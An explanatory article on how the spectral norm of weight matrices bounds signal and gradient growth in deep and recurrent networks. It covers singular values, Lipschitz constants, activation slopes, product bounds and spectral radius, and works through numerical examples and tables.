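# Spectral norm of weight matrices and whether deep network layers contract or expand signals

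## How a weight matrix stretches and shrinks a signal

The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which that matrix can lengthen a vector. In deep learning, it measures how much a single layer can amplify its input. A network may apply a hundred or more layers in sequence, so even a slight tendency to enlarge or shrink the signal compounds quickly. The spectral norm is an upper bound on the enlargement, but it is much harder to tell how close a real network comes to that bound, and the bound does not necessarily give much information about shrinking.

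### A network as repeated multiplication

The plainest kind of deep network repeats two operations. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix, a grid of numbers that training adjusts, and adds a vector of constants, the bias. It then applies an activation function, a fixed curve, to every entry separately. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, write layer l as

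hˡ = Wˡxˡ⁻¹ + bˡ,  xˡ = φ(hˡ)

where xˡ⁻¹ is the vector arriving from the layer below, Wˡ the weight matrix, bˡ the bias and φ the activation function. A common choice for φ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Another is tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The number of layers is the depth L, the number of entries in each vector is the width n, and the vector that travels from layer to layer is the signal.

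The matrix makes each output number a weighted sum of all the input numbers. The activation function acts on each entry separately, and neither ReLU nor tanh moves an entry further from zero. Leaving the bias aside, only the matrices in a ReLU or tanh network can therefore increase the signal's Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

If each layer lengthened the signal by 10 percent, the signal would be about 13,800 times its original length after 100 layers. If each layer shortened it by 10 percent, about 0.00003 of the original length would remain. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Modular Manifolds*, gives two reasons to avoid both outcomes. Numbers that are too large or too small can fall outside the range a computer can represent. The training algorithm is also harder to design when weights change size during training, because the speed of learning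 depends on how large each update is relative to the weights. Training also sends a gradient (how the error responds to each number) backwards through the same layers, and the same compounding makes gradients vanish or explode.

### One matrix in full

Take a layer of width 2 whose weight matrix W has rows (0.6, 0) and (0.8, 1.0), with no bias and, for now, no activation function. It turns an input (x₁, x₂) into (0.6x₁, 0.8x₁ + x₂). By Pythagoras, the squared length of the output is

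(0.6x₁)² + (0.8x₁ + x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² + 1.6x₁x₂.

The first two terms on the right add up to the squared length of the input, so only the last term can change the length. The output is longer than the input when the two input numbers have the same sign, shorter when they have opposite signs, and the same length when either is zero.

In their Stanford lecture slides *Matrix norm*, Boyd and Lall call the ratio of output length to input length the gain of the matrix in the direction of the input. Gain depends only on direction, because doubling the input also doubles the output, so we need only consider inputs of length 1. For those inputs, x₁x₂ lies between −1/2 and 1/2, so the squared gain ranges from 0.2 to 1.8 and the gain from about 0.45 to about 1.34.

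| Input of length 1 | Output | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.60, 0.80) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | (0.42, 1.27) | 1.34 |
| (0.71, −0.71) | (0.42, −0.14) | 0.45 |
| (0.45, −0.89) | (0.27, −0.54) | 0.60 |

This layer lengthens signals in half of all directions and shortens them in the other half, so it makes little sense to ask whether it expands or contracts signals.

### Singular values and the spectral norm

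Inputs of length 1 form a circle, which W maps to an ellipse. The ellipse's furthest and nearest points are 1.34 and 0.45 from its centre. These distances, the lengths of its semi-axes, are the singular values of W. In higher dimensions, a matrix maps the unit sphere to an ellipsoid, possibly a flattened one, and its semi-axis lengths are again the singular values.

Boyd and Lall, in *Singular Value Decomposition*, break the action of any matrix into three steps: rotate the input, stretch or shrink it along the axes by the singular values, and rotate it again. The two rotations generally differ. In the example, the input direction that grows most is the diagonal (1, 1), which the matrix sends to the much steeper (0.6, 1.8). The direction that shrinks most, (1, −1), goes to (0.6, −0.2). The two inputs are at right angles to each other, as are the two outputs, but the outputs point in different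 directions from the inputs.

An eigenvector is an input that the matrix only scales, possibly reversing its direction, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. W has eigenvalues 0.6 and 1, which correspond to the last and second rows of the table. Neither exceeds 1, yet the layer lengthens (1, 1) by a third. Eigenvalues give growth rates when the same matrix is applied repeatedly, not the most it can lengthen an input in a single application.

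The spectral norm ‖W‖ is the largest singular value, here √1.8 ≈ 1.34. In symbols it is the maximum of ‖Wx‖/‖x‖ over all non-zero inputs x, so that

‖Wx‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖x‖

for every x. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, point out that the two sides agree when x lines up with the most-stretched direction, and that the inequality can otherwise be very loose, above all when x meets only the small singular values. The input (0.71, −0.71) shows how loose. The inequality allows an output of length 1.34 and the actual output has length 0.45, a third of that.

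The standard way to find the gains of a larger matrix is to multiply the transpose of W (W with rows and columns swapped) by W, find the eigenvalues of the result, and take their square roots. In the example, WᵀW has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1) and eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2, which agrees with the algebra above. The sizes of the entries are a poor guide to the gains. Boyd and Lall give the example of a matrix with rows (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6). No entry is smaller than 1, and the largest gain is 9.53, but the smallest is only 0.514 because the large entries almost cancel along one direction.

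A weight matrix and its transpose have the same spectral norm, ‖Wᵀ‖ = ‖W‖. During training, the backward pass multiplies gradients by the transposed weight matrices, so each matrix can lengthen a gradient by a factor of at most ‖W‖, the same limit that applies to a signal in the forward pass.

When a layer changes the width, the signal's length depends on the number of entries as well as their size. A vector of 4,000 ones is twice as long as a vector of 1,000 ones, although no entry is bigger. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026), a paper on training language models, therefore uses root-mean-square size, which is length divided by the square root of the number of entries. The largest gain in root-mean-square size is the spectral norm times √(input width / output width). For a square matrix the square root is 1, so both measures give the same gain.

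### The Frobenius norm and the typical direction

The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is the length of the matrix written out as one long vector. In the example, the squares are 0.36, 0.64 and 1, which add up to 2. The squared singular values, 1.8 and 0.2, also add up to 2, because the squared Frobenius norm always equals the sum of the squared singular values.

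It also gives the average effect of the matrix. For an input of length 1 in a random direction, x₁x₂ is equally likely to be positive or negative by the same amount, so the term 1.6x₁x₂ averages to zero and the mean squared gain is exactly 1. With n inputs, all the cross terms average to zero and each xᵢ² averages 1/n, so the mean squared gain is ‖W‖_F²/n. Its square root is the root-mean-square gain over random directions.

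A layer's **worst-case gain** is the largest factor by which it lengthens any direction, and its **typical gain** is the root-mean-square factor for a random direction. For a matrix alone, these are ‖W‖ and ‖W‖_F/√n. The example has a worst-case gain of 1.34 and a typical gain of 1, so it preserves length on average but lengthens some inputs by about a third and shrinks others by more than half.

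The typical gain never exceeds the worst-case gain, and equals it only when all the singular values are the same. It is smallest, at ‖W‖/√n, when only one singular value is non-zero. For a spectral norm of 1.34, the typical gain must therefore lie between 0.95 and 1.34 at width 2, but can be anywhere from 0.02 to 1.34 at width 4,096. Two wide layers can have the same spectral norm even though one keeps nearly every signal at a healthy size and the other shrinks nearly every signal almost to zero.

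### From lengths to differences

Often the quantity of interest is the difference between two signals, such as the activations for a photograph and for a slightly noisy copy of it. A layer can enlarge both signals while shrinking the difference between them. For example, a layer of width 1 that halves its input and adds 10 sends 0 to 10 and 8 to 14, so both signals grow while the distance between them falls from 8 to 4. The bias shifts every signal by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the differences between them.

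The Lipschitz constant K of a map is the smallest number such that any two inputs a distance d apart give outputs at most K·d apart. A map is a contraction if K is below 1 and non-expansive if K is at most 1. The halving layer has K = 1/2, so it is a contraction. In a linear layer, the bias cancels in the difference between two outputs, leaving W(x − y), so the Lipschitz constant equals the spectral norm of W. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) states this in its proposition on linear layers.

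With an activation function, how much a layer stretches a small difference depends on where the input lies. The Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs at one point, describes this stretching. It acts on small changes around that point much as a weight matrix acts on whole vectors. For a single layer it is DW, where W is the weight matrix and D is a diagonal matrix holding the activation function's slope at each entry. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) uses this factorization.

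If ReLU follows the example matrix W, the layer's Jacobian depends on the input. At the input (1, 1), W gives (0.6, 1.8). Both entries are positive, so ReLU has slope 1 for each and the Jacobian is W itself, with singular values 1.34 and 0.45. At (1, −1), W gives (0.6, −0.2). ReLU sets the negative entry to zero, which makes the second row of the Jacobian zero and leaves singular values of 0.6 and 0. The layer can therefore enlarge a small difference by up to about a third near the first point, but it shrinks every small difference by at least 40 percent near the second.

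The Lipschitz constant K measures the largest stretch at any point. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026), K is the maximum length of the gradient for a smooth function with a single output on a convex domain (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points). For a layer with many outputs, K is the maximum spectral norm of the Jacobian. The ReLU layer above has K ≈ 1.34, the spectral norm of its Jacobian at (1, 1), and the smaller stretch around (1, −1) does not affect K.

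### What one number can say about many layers

For a whole network, the Jacobian from input to output is the product of the layers' Jacobians, Dᴸ Wᴸ ⋯ D¹ W¹. Its singular values determine the network's worst-case and typical gain at each input. Pennington and colleagues note that the usual ways of choosing random starting weights aim to keep the mean squared singular value of this product near 1. This preserves the length of a random vector on average, but the worst-case gain can still be large. They study a stricter condition, dynamical isometry, in which every singular value stays near 1.

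Depth can widen the gap between the largest gain and the typical gain. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found that the product of many random matrices preserved the length of a typical vector by strongly amplifying a few directions and shrinking all the others.

The spectral norm of a weight matrix, its largest singular value, is the most that matrix can stretch a signal. A deep stack of layers may stretch a signal far less than the product of its spectral norms, because each layer's input may point far from the direction that layer stretches most, and activation functions switch off some entries along the way. Other components can make a network stretch signals more than the spectral norms suggest. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) proves that in networks with batch normalization, a common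 step that rescales activations, the Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with depth even when every weight matrix has spectral norm 1.

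## The bound for one layer and for a stack of layers

When two signals pass through a layer, the weight matrix stretches or shrinks the difference between them, and the activation function then does the same to each entry of that difference. The matrix can enlarge the difference by at most a factor of its spectral norm ‖W‖, and the activation function by at most its steepest slope, γ. The whole layer can therefore enlarge the difference by at most a factor of γ‖W‖, and multiplying these factors over all the layers gives a limit for the whole network.

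### One layer

Applying the matrix and bias to two inputs x and y gives outputs that differ by W(x − y), as in the previous section. The length of this difference is at most ‖W‖ · ‖x − y‖.

The activation function φ then acts on each entry separately. Suppose some entry is p for one signal and q for the other. If the slope of φ never exceeds γ in absolute value, the curve can rise or fall by at most γ|p − q| between p and q. Each entry of the difference therefore grows by a factor of at most γ, and so does the length of the whole vector. Putting the two steps together,

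‖φ(Wx + b) − φ(Wy + b)‖ ≤ γ‖W(x − y)‖ ≤ γ‖W‖ · ‖x − y‖.

The layer's Lipschitz constant is at most γ‖W‖. The Jacobian DW gives the same limit for small differences, because the diagonal matrix D stretches a vector by at most its largest absolute entry, and its entries are slopes of the activation function, which are at most γ in size. ReLU has no slope at zero, so Katende (2025), in *A Learning Stability Profile for Finite-Dimensional Learning Dynamics*, proves the Jacobian bound only where every layer is differentiable. The bound for differences also holds at points where a layer is not differentiable.

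The choice of activation function can decide whether a layer contracts. The sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, has slope at most 1/4. If it follows the 2 × 2 matrix of the previous section, whose spectral norm is 1.34, the layer multiplies the distance between any two inputs by at most 1.34 × 1/4 ≈ 0.34, so it is a contraction.

For a single layer, the bound is often exact. If W is square and invertible, some input puts every activation at its steepest slope, γ, and the Jacobian there is γW. For other matrices, the bound can be too high. For example, a ReLU layer with one input, two outputs, weights 1 and −1, and no bias has a weight matrix with spectral norm √2 ≈ 1.41. But for any input at least one output is zero, and the layer never increases the distance between two inputs.

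### Slopes of common activation functions

γ is the largest slope of the activation function. The slope of ReLU is 0 or 1, so its γ is 1. The slope of tanh is 1 − tanh²(x), which peaks at 1 when x = 0, as *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* (2025) sets out. The sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) has slope σ(1 − σ), which is largest when σ = 1/2. This gives γ = 1/4, which *Aggregation Buffer* (2025) also derives.

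GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, is xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Luo and colleagues differentiate it twice to find its steepest slope. The slope is Φ(x) + xΦ′(x), and its derivative is Φ′(x)(2 − x²). Since Φ′ is always positive, the slope peaks at x = √2, where it equals 1.1289. The slopes at x and −x add up to 1, so the lowest slope is −0.1289, at x = −√2. SiLU, which is x times the sigmoid of x, behaves similarly, and *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) gives its steepest slope as 1.0998.

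| Activation | Range of slopes | γ | Steepest at | Threshold for ‖W‖ (1/γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 or 1 | 1 | every positive input | 1 |
| tanh | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| sigmoid | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 4 |
| GELU | −0.129 to 1.129 | 1.129 | 1.41 | 0.886 |
| SiLU | −0.100 to 1.100 | 1.100 | 2.40 | 0.909 |

A layer is a contraction when the spectral norm of its weight matrix is below the threshold in the last column. The threshold for the sigmoid is four times that for tanh, although the two curves have the same shape up to shifting and rescaling. The threshold for GELU is slightly below 1, so a GELU network whose weight matrices have spectral norm exactly 1 is not guaranteed to be non-expansive. For 50 such layers, the upper bound on expansion is 1.129⁵⁰, or about 430.

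Some functions have no finite γ. Hardshrink sets inputs near zero to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so its output jumps at the edges of the zeroed range. Two inputs on either side of a jump can be arbitrarily close, but their outputs still differ by at least the size of the jump. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* lists its constant as infinite.

### A stack of layers

The first layer turns a distance d into at most K₁d, where K₁ is its Lipschitz constant. The second turns that into at most K₂K₁d, and so on up the stack. Replacing each constant by its limit gives the product bound for a network of depth L:

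K ≤ γ‖W¹‖ · γ‖W²‖ ⋯ γ‖Wᴸ‖.

Many networks have no activation function after the last matrix, so their bound has one fewer factor of γ. For three tanh layers with spectral norms 2, 0.5 and 1.5, the bound is 1.5. With sigmoid layers, it is 1.5/64, or about 0.023.

*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* also states the bound for convolutional layers. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, along its input. This is equivalent to multiplying the input by a large matrix, and the bound uses that matrix's spectral norm, not the kernel's. For example, a kernel that adds each entry to its neighbour has two weights of 1, so its norm as a small matrix is √2. But the convolution doubles a long constant signal, so the factor in the product bound is 2.

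The derivation assumes that the network contains only linear steps and element-wise activation functions, which excludes normalization layers. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* constructs networks with normalization, at widths as small as 2, whose Lipschitz constants grow exponentially with depth.

### The backward gradient

The same product limits the gradient that training sends backwards. Let gˡ be the gradient of the error with respect to the signal xˡ that leaves layer l. The chain rule gives

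gˡ⁻¹ = (Wˡ)ᵀ Dˡ gˡ.

The diagonal matrix multiplies the norm of gˡ by at most γ, and the transposed weight matrix multiplies the norm of the result by at most ‖(Wˡ)ᵀ‖, which equals ‖Wˡ‖. One step back through the layer therefore multiplies the gradient's norm by at most γ‖Wˡ‖, the same bound as for a difference going forward through the layer.

Vorontsov, Trabelsi and colleagues (2017), in *On orthogonality and learning recurrent networks with long term dependencies*, describe the weight matrix as applying the same gain forward and backward. That holds for the largest gain, but a layer can scale a particular signal and gradient by different amounts. The example matrix of the previous section keeps the signal (1, 0) at length 1, while its transpose shrinks the gradient (1, 0) to length 0.6.

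Training updates the weights using the gradient with respect to Wˡ. Its Frobenius norm is the length of Dˡgˡ times the length of the incoming signal xˡ⁻¹. If gˡ shrinks to almost nothing on its way back while the activations keep an ordinary size, the early layers receive almost no update, though the last layers still learn.

### What follows from the factors

If γ‖Wˡ‖ ≤ c < 1 in every layer, a network of L layers shrinks the difference between any two inputs, and every backward gradient, to at most cᴸ times its original length. With c = 0.9 and L = 50, this factor is about 0.005. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) proves the bound for gradients, with exponent L − 1 because the gradient crosses L − 1 layers between the last and the first.

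A common limit c below 1 on every layer's norm guarantees that the bound shrinks exponentially with depth, but norms that are each below 1 without such a limit do not. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) infers exponentially small gradients from the premise that every layer's norm is below 1. That is a fair summary for one fixed depth, but the premise is slightly too weak for a claim about growing depth. If the norms are 1 − 1/4, 1 − 1/9, 1 − 1/16 and so on, each is below 1, yet their product never falls below 1/2. A norm of 0.999 in every layer does satisfy a common limit, but after 50 layers the bound still allows 95 percent of the original length.

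Signals and gradients can explode only if the product bound grows, which requires some of the factors to exceed 1. A factor of 1.1 in each of 50 layers allows growth of up to about 117 times, but a network with those factors could also preserve its signals or shrink them to nothing.

Both halves of the argument come from the same inequality, which sets an upper bound. If the bound tends to zero, the quantity below it must too, so a factor bounded below 1 is *sufficient* for vanishing, though vanishing can happen without it. The quantity can explode only if its bound grows, so a factor above 1 is *necessary* for exploding, but it isn't sufficient because the quantity can stay small while the bound grows.

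A borderline case between them has a factor of 1 + 1/l in layer l. The product over L layers is then exactly L + 1, so the bound grows without limit, but only linearly with depth. Katende distinguishes this from exponential growth. If the growth rate per layer tends to zero, the gain cannot grow exponentially, but it can still grow without limit as a power of the depth.

*The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers* shows weight matrices whose norms rise well above 1 during training, so the bound often can't be used to determine whether a layer contracts or expands signals. Small examples show how misleading the bound can be when the norm is above 1.

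### Large norms and vanishing signals

For example, two linear layers of width 2 could have the weight matrices diag(2, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 2). The first matrix doubles the first entry of a vector and shrinks the second to a tenth, and the second matrix does the reverse. Each has spectral norm 2, so the product bound is 4. Together they multiply every vector by 0.2, so the bound is 20 times the true norm.

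Repeating the pair 25 times gives a 50-layer network whose bound is 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵, while its true gain is 0.2²⁵, about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. If all 50 layers are diag(2, 0.1) instead, the spectral norms are the same, but the network reaches the bound because it multiplies the vector (1, 0) by 2⁵⁰. It also multiplies (0, 1) by 10⁻⁵⁰.

Spectral norms alone cannot distinguish these two networks, which differ in how their layers align. A stack reaches the product bound only if each layer's most-stretched output points in the direction that the next layer stretches most.

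Activation functions can reduce a signal to zero even when the weight matrices preserve its length. For example, a two-layer ReLU network without biases can have the identity as its first weight matrix and the negative identity as its second. Both matrices are orthogonal, so all their singular values are 1 and the product bound is 1. The first layer's outputs are never negative, so the second matrix makes every positive entry negative, and the second ReLU sets those entries to zero. The network outputs zero for every input, so its true Lipschitz constant is 0.

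This construction is extreme, but milder versions appear in practice. Vorontsov and colleagues note that the activation function's Jacobian D usually shrinks signals, by an amount that depends on the data. They trained recurrent networks, which apply one layer repeatedly to the items of a sequence, on a copying task in which the network must remember ten symbols, wait, and then reproduce them. The task was far harder with ReLU or tanh than with no activation function. With tanh, even a wait of 100 steps required thousands of passes through the training data and a penalty that pushed the weights towards orthogonality. On a second task, adding two numbers seen far apart in a sequence of 1,000, ReLU networks with exactly orthogonal weights never improved on a constant guess in 2,000 passes. Networks with unconstrained weights also failed. Neither experiment isolates the activation function as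 the cause, since orthogonal weights also restrict what a network can represent.

The sigmoid and tanh flatten out far from zero, so a large weight tends to push entries to where the slope is tiny. Hochreiter worked this out for a single connection in *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions*. The factor for one step back is the weight times the sigmoid's slope, and for a fixed non-zero incoming activation it falls to zero as the weight grows. With an incoming activation of 1 and no bias, Hochreiter's formula gives a largest factor of about 0.22, at a weight of about 1.54. A weight of 10 has a bound of 10/4 = 2.5 but an actual factor of about 0.0005. A bias can shift the entry back to the steep part of the curve, so the bound of 2.5 is still attainable in principle.

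Because the slope depends on the input, the same network can expand signals at some inputs and contract them at others. Take a tanh network of width 1 with weight 2 in every layer and no biases. At input 0, every activation is 0 and every slope is 1, so the gradient doubles at each layer and equals the product bound of 2⁵⁰ after 50 layers. For any other input, the activations approach 0.96 or −0.96, where the slope is 0.083 and each layer multiplies small differences by 0.17. The network's Lipschitz constant is therefore 2⁵⁰, although the gradient vanishes for almost every input.

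### Differences and magnitudes

The product bound limits the difference between two signals. It also applies directly to the size of a single signal if the network maps a zero input to a zero output, because the size of an output is then its distance from the output for zero. ReLU, tanh and GELU networks without biases meet this condition.

The conclusion fails for the sigmoid, which maps 0 to 0.5. For example, in a sigmoid network of width 1 with weight 2 in every layer and no biases, each layer has a factor of 2 × 1/4 = 1/2, so it at least halves the difference between any two signals. Here are the signals for inputs 0 and 1.

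| After layer | Signal from input 0 | Signal from input 1 | Difference | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.381 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.853 | 0.122 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.812 | 0.846 | 0.035 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.835 | 0.845 | 0.009 | 0.063 |

Both signals settle near 0.844, but the difference between them shrinks toward zero, so after a few more layers the network's output barely depends on its input. Monitoring only the size of the activations would not reveal this problem. The difference shrinks faster than the bound requires, and each layer eventually multiplies it by about 0.26, because the signals settle where the sigmoid's slope is much smaller than 1/4.

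A general statement covers both cases. If every layer has a factor of at most c, with c below 1, and sends a zero input to an output no longer than β, then

‖xᴸ‖ ≤ cᴸ‖x⁰‖ + β/(1 − c).

The first term is the input's contribution, which shrinks with depth. The second is a level that the biases and the activation function can sustain at any depth. With c = 0.9 and β = 1, that level can be as high as 10. Activations in a stack of contractions therefore cannot explode unless the biases grow, but they can easily stay at a constant, uninformative size.

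GELU can also widen the difference between two inputs while shrinking both. It multiplies x by a probability, so it never moves an entry further from zero and never lengthens a signal. But it sends 1 to 0.841 and 2 to 1.954, which widens the gap between them from 1 to 1.11. This is why the GELU threshold in the table is below 1.

### Conditions that would rule out vanishing

A guarantee against vanishing requires a lower bound on each layer's gain, which comes from the smallest singular value s of W, not the spectral norm. If W does not reduce the width, then ‖Wv‖ ≥ s‖v‖ for every vector v. If the slopes of the activation function are also at least m > 0 in absolute value, the layer's Jacobian scales every small difference by a factor of at least ms. The product of these factors over L layers is a lower bound on the gain of the stack, just as the product of the factors γ‖W‖ is an upper bound.

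None of the activation functions in the table has such an m. ReLU has slope 0 for negative inputs, the slopes of tanh and the sigmoid approach 0 for large positive or negative inputs, and the slopes of GELU and SiLU cross 0 as they change from negative to positive. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative entries by a small constant instead of zeroing them, does have one. With a constant of 0.1 and orthogonal weights, the floor for 50 layers is 10⁻⁵⁰, which is too small to give any practical protection. The floor assumes that every entry is negative in every layer, so it can be as loose as the ceiling.

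A layer has both a floor of at least 1 and a ceiling of at most 1 when ms ≥ 1 ≥ γ‖W‖. Since m ≤ γ and s ≤ ‖W‖, this forces m = γ and s = ‖W‖. Every weight matrix must then be a multiple of an orthogonal matrix, and the activation function must have a slope of constant size. Linear functions have this property, and so does the absolute value, which preserves small differences almost everywhere but still sends 1 and −1 to the same output. Ordinary activation functions lack this property, so they cannot satisfy both bounds in every layer. Dynamical isometry instead requires the singular values of the whole network's Jacobian to stay near 1.

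A layer with fewer outputs than inputs must send some input direction to zero, so the ratio of output norm to input norm has no positive lower bound. The backward pass multiplies by the transposed matrix, which maps the smaller width to the larger, so it may still preserve every gradient. In a layer with more outputs than inputs, the forward pass can preserve every direction, but the backward pass must send some gradient directions to zero.

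Vorontsov and colleagues tested how closely the singular values need to stay around 1. They factored a recurrent network's weight matrix into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, and kept every singular value between 1 − μ and 1 + μ for a chosen margin μ. Without an activation function, a margin of 0.1 allows total gains from 0.005 to 117 over 50 steps. On the copying task, networks with wider margins generally learned faster. But at 10,000 steps, networks with margins above 0.001 learned more slowly than the one at 0.001, and the network with no margin failed to learn. Even a margin of 0.001 allows gains from about 0.00005 to 22,000 over that many steps, so the best networks did not need the strict guarantee of exact orthogonality.

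### Where the argument came from

The argument came from work on recurrent networks, where a sequence of a few hundred items makes a network a few hundred layers deep. Sepp Hochreiter analysed the vanishing gradient in a 1991 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich. His later article gives the matrix version, in which the error flowing from one unit back to another over q steps changes by a factor of at most n(γ‖W‖)^q, where n is the number of units and ‖W‖ is any matrix norm compatible with a vector norm.

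In his numerical example, Hochreiter used the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. Qi, Wang and Zhang (2023), in *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant*, explain that a linear layer's Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm if one measures distance by Euclidean length, and this largest row sum if one measures it by the largest absolute entry. With sigmoid units, the error decays exponentially if every weight is below 4/n in absolute value, where n is the number of units. For 100 units, the threshold is 0.04.

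The article also reports that, on a task that required a network to remember its first symbol, a standard gradient method succeeded in up to 78 percent of trials with a delay of 4 steps and in none with a delay of 10 after more than five million training sequences. These experiments did not measure weight norms, so they illustrate the problem but do not test the bound.

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, showed that gradient-based learning becomes harder as the span of the dependencies grows. A follow-up, *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-term Dependencies*, traces the difficulty to the product of Jacobian matrices. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2013), in *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks*, extended the 1994 derivation from a single hidden unit to whole matrices, and most later work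 cites their version.

Pascanu and colleagues prove this by bounding the Jacobian for one time step. Let λ₁ be the largest singular value of the recurrent weight matrix and suppose λ₁ < 1/γ. The Jacobian then has norm at most η = λ₁γ, which is below 1. The network uses the same matrix at every step, so the same bound applies each time, and a gradient that travels back over t − k steps shrinks to at most a fraction η^(t−k) of its original norm. Exploding gradients therefore require λ₁ > 1/γ. Pascanu and colleagues give γ = 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the sigmoid.

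An early preprint of the paper had "eigenvalue" where the proof needs the largest singular value, which the published version corrects. The difference matters because eigenvalues do not limit how much a matrix can lengthen a vector. For example, suppose one layer has a weight matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0), and the next has a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0). All the eigenvalues of both matrices are 0. The first matrix sends (0, 1) to (2, 0), the second sends that to (0, 4), and ReLU changes neither result. If the two layers alternate, each pair quadruples this signal, but a test based on eigenvalues would predict that it vanishes. Each matrix has singular values 2 and 0, so the correct bound for a pair is 2 × 2 = 4.

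Later restatements mostly preserve the condition. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* attributes its theorem to Hochreiter and to Bengio and colleagues, and separates two causes of vanishing gradients, weight matrices that contract and activation functions that have flattened out. Spectral norms measure only the first. In *A Survey of Recursive and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Liu, Xu and Song (2025) state the singular-value condition correctly but wrongly say that, without an activation function, gradients neither vanish nor explode when the spectral radius (the largest absolute eigenvalue) is below 1. Pascanu and colleagues show that gradients do vanish over long spans in this case, because the network multiplies by the same matrix at every step.

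## Applying the same layer many times: spectral norm against spectral radius

A recurrent network applies one weight matrix at every step, and a looped network applies one block of layers repeatedly. For a single repeated layer, the product bound after t steps is (γ‖W‖)ᵗ. Each step's input is the previous step's output, so if W maps the direction it stretches most to one it stretches less, growth cannot continue at the rate ‖W‖.

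The example matrix with rows (0.6, 0) and (0.8, 1.0) has spectral norm 1.34, so the product bound for 50 applications without an activation function is about 2.4 million. But its powers approach the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (2, 1), and repeated application never lengthens a vector by more than a factor of √5 ≈ 2.24. The long-run growth rate is 1, the larger eigenvalue.

### Gelfand's formula

Gelfand's formula, named after the mathematician Israel Gelfand, expresses the spectral radius ρ(W), the largest absolute eigenvalue, through norms:

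ρ(W) = lim ‖Wᵏ‖^(1/k) as k → ∞.

Here ‖Wᵏ‖ is the worst-case gain over k steps, and its k-th root is the average gain per step. The spectral radius is therefore the worst-case gain per step in the long run. If it is below 1, the powers of W shrink to zero, however large ‖W‖ is. If it is above 1, they grow without limit. If it is exactly 1, they may stay bounded, as they do for the example matrix, or grow, as they do in proportion to k for the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1).

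The radius never exceeds the norm:

ρ(W) ≤ ‖W‖.

Multiplying an eigenvector by W changes its length by a factor of |λ|, where λ is its eigenvalue. No vector can grow by more than a factor of ‖W‖, so ρ(W) ≤ ‖W‖. The same argument applied to Wᵏ gives ρ(W) ≤ ‖Wᵏ‖^(1/k) for every positive integer k, so ρ(W) is below 1 if ‖Wᵏ‖ is below 1 for even one k.

The spectral norm and spectral radius are equal for normal matrices, which satisfy WWᵀ = WᵀW. Symmetric, diagonal and rotation matrices are all normal. Normal matrices have orthogonal eigenvectors, so growth along one cannot add to growth along another. Therefore ‖Wᵏ‖ = ‖W‖ᵏ, and the product bound is exact when there is no activation function.

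### Growth before decay

For other matrices, the spectral norm can be much larger than the spectral radius. Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, gives the example of the matrix with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9). Both eigenvalues are 0.9. One application turns (x₁, x₂) into (0.9x₁ + 5x₂, 0.9x₂), which scales each entry by 0.9 but also adds five times the second entry to the first.

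Squaring the matrix gives rows (0.81, 9) and (0, 0.81), where the top-right corner is 0.9 × 5 + 5 × 0.9. Cubing it gives (0.729, 12.15) and (0, 0.729). In general, the k-th power has 0.9ᵏ on the diagonal and 5k × 0.9ᵏ⁻¹ in the corner. From step k to step k + 1, the corner changes by a factor of 0.9(k + 1)/k. This factor is above 1 for k below 9, equal to 1 at k = 9, and below 1 afterwards, so the corner peaks at steps 9 and 10.

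A 2×2 matrix with a on the diagonal, c in one off-diagonal entry and 0 in the other has spectral norm (c + √(c² + 4a²))/2, which gives the values below.

| Steps k | Worst-case gain ‖Wᵏ‖ | Average per step ‖Wᵏ‖^(1/k) | Product bound ‖W‖ᵏ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.16 | 5.16 | 5.16 |
| 2 | 9.07 | 3.01 | 26.6 |
| 5 | 16.4 | 1.75 | 3,650 |
| 10 | 19.4 | 1.35 | 1.3 × 10⁷ |
| 20 | 13.5 | 1.14 | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ |
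| 54 | 1.01 | 1.0003 | 2.9 × 10³⁸ |
| 55 | 0.93 | 0.999 | 1.5 × 10³⁹ |
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.959 | 1.7 × 10⁷¹ |

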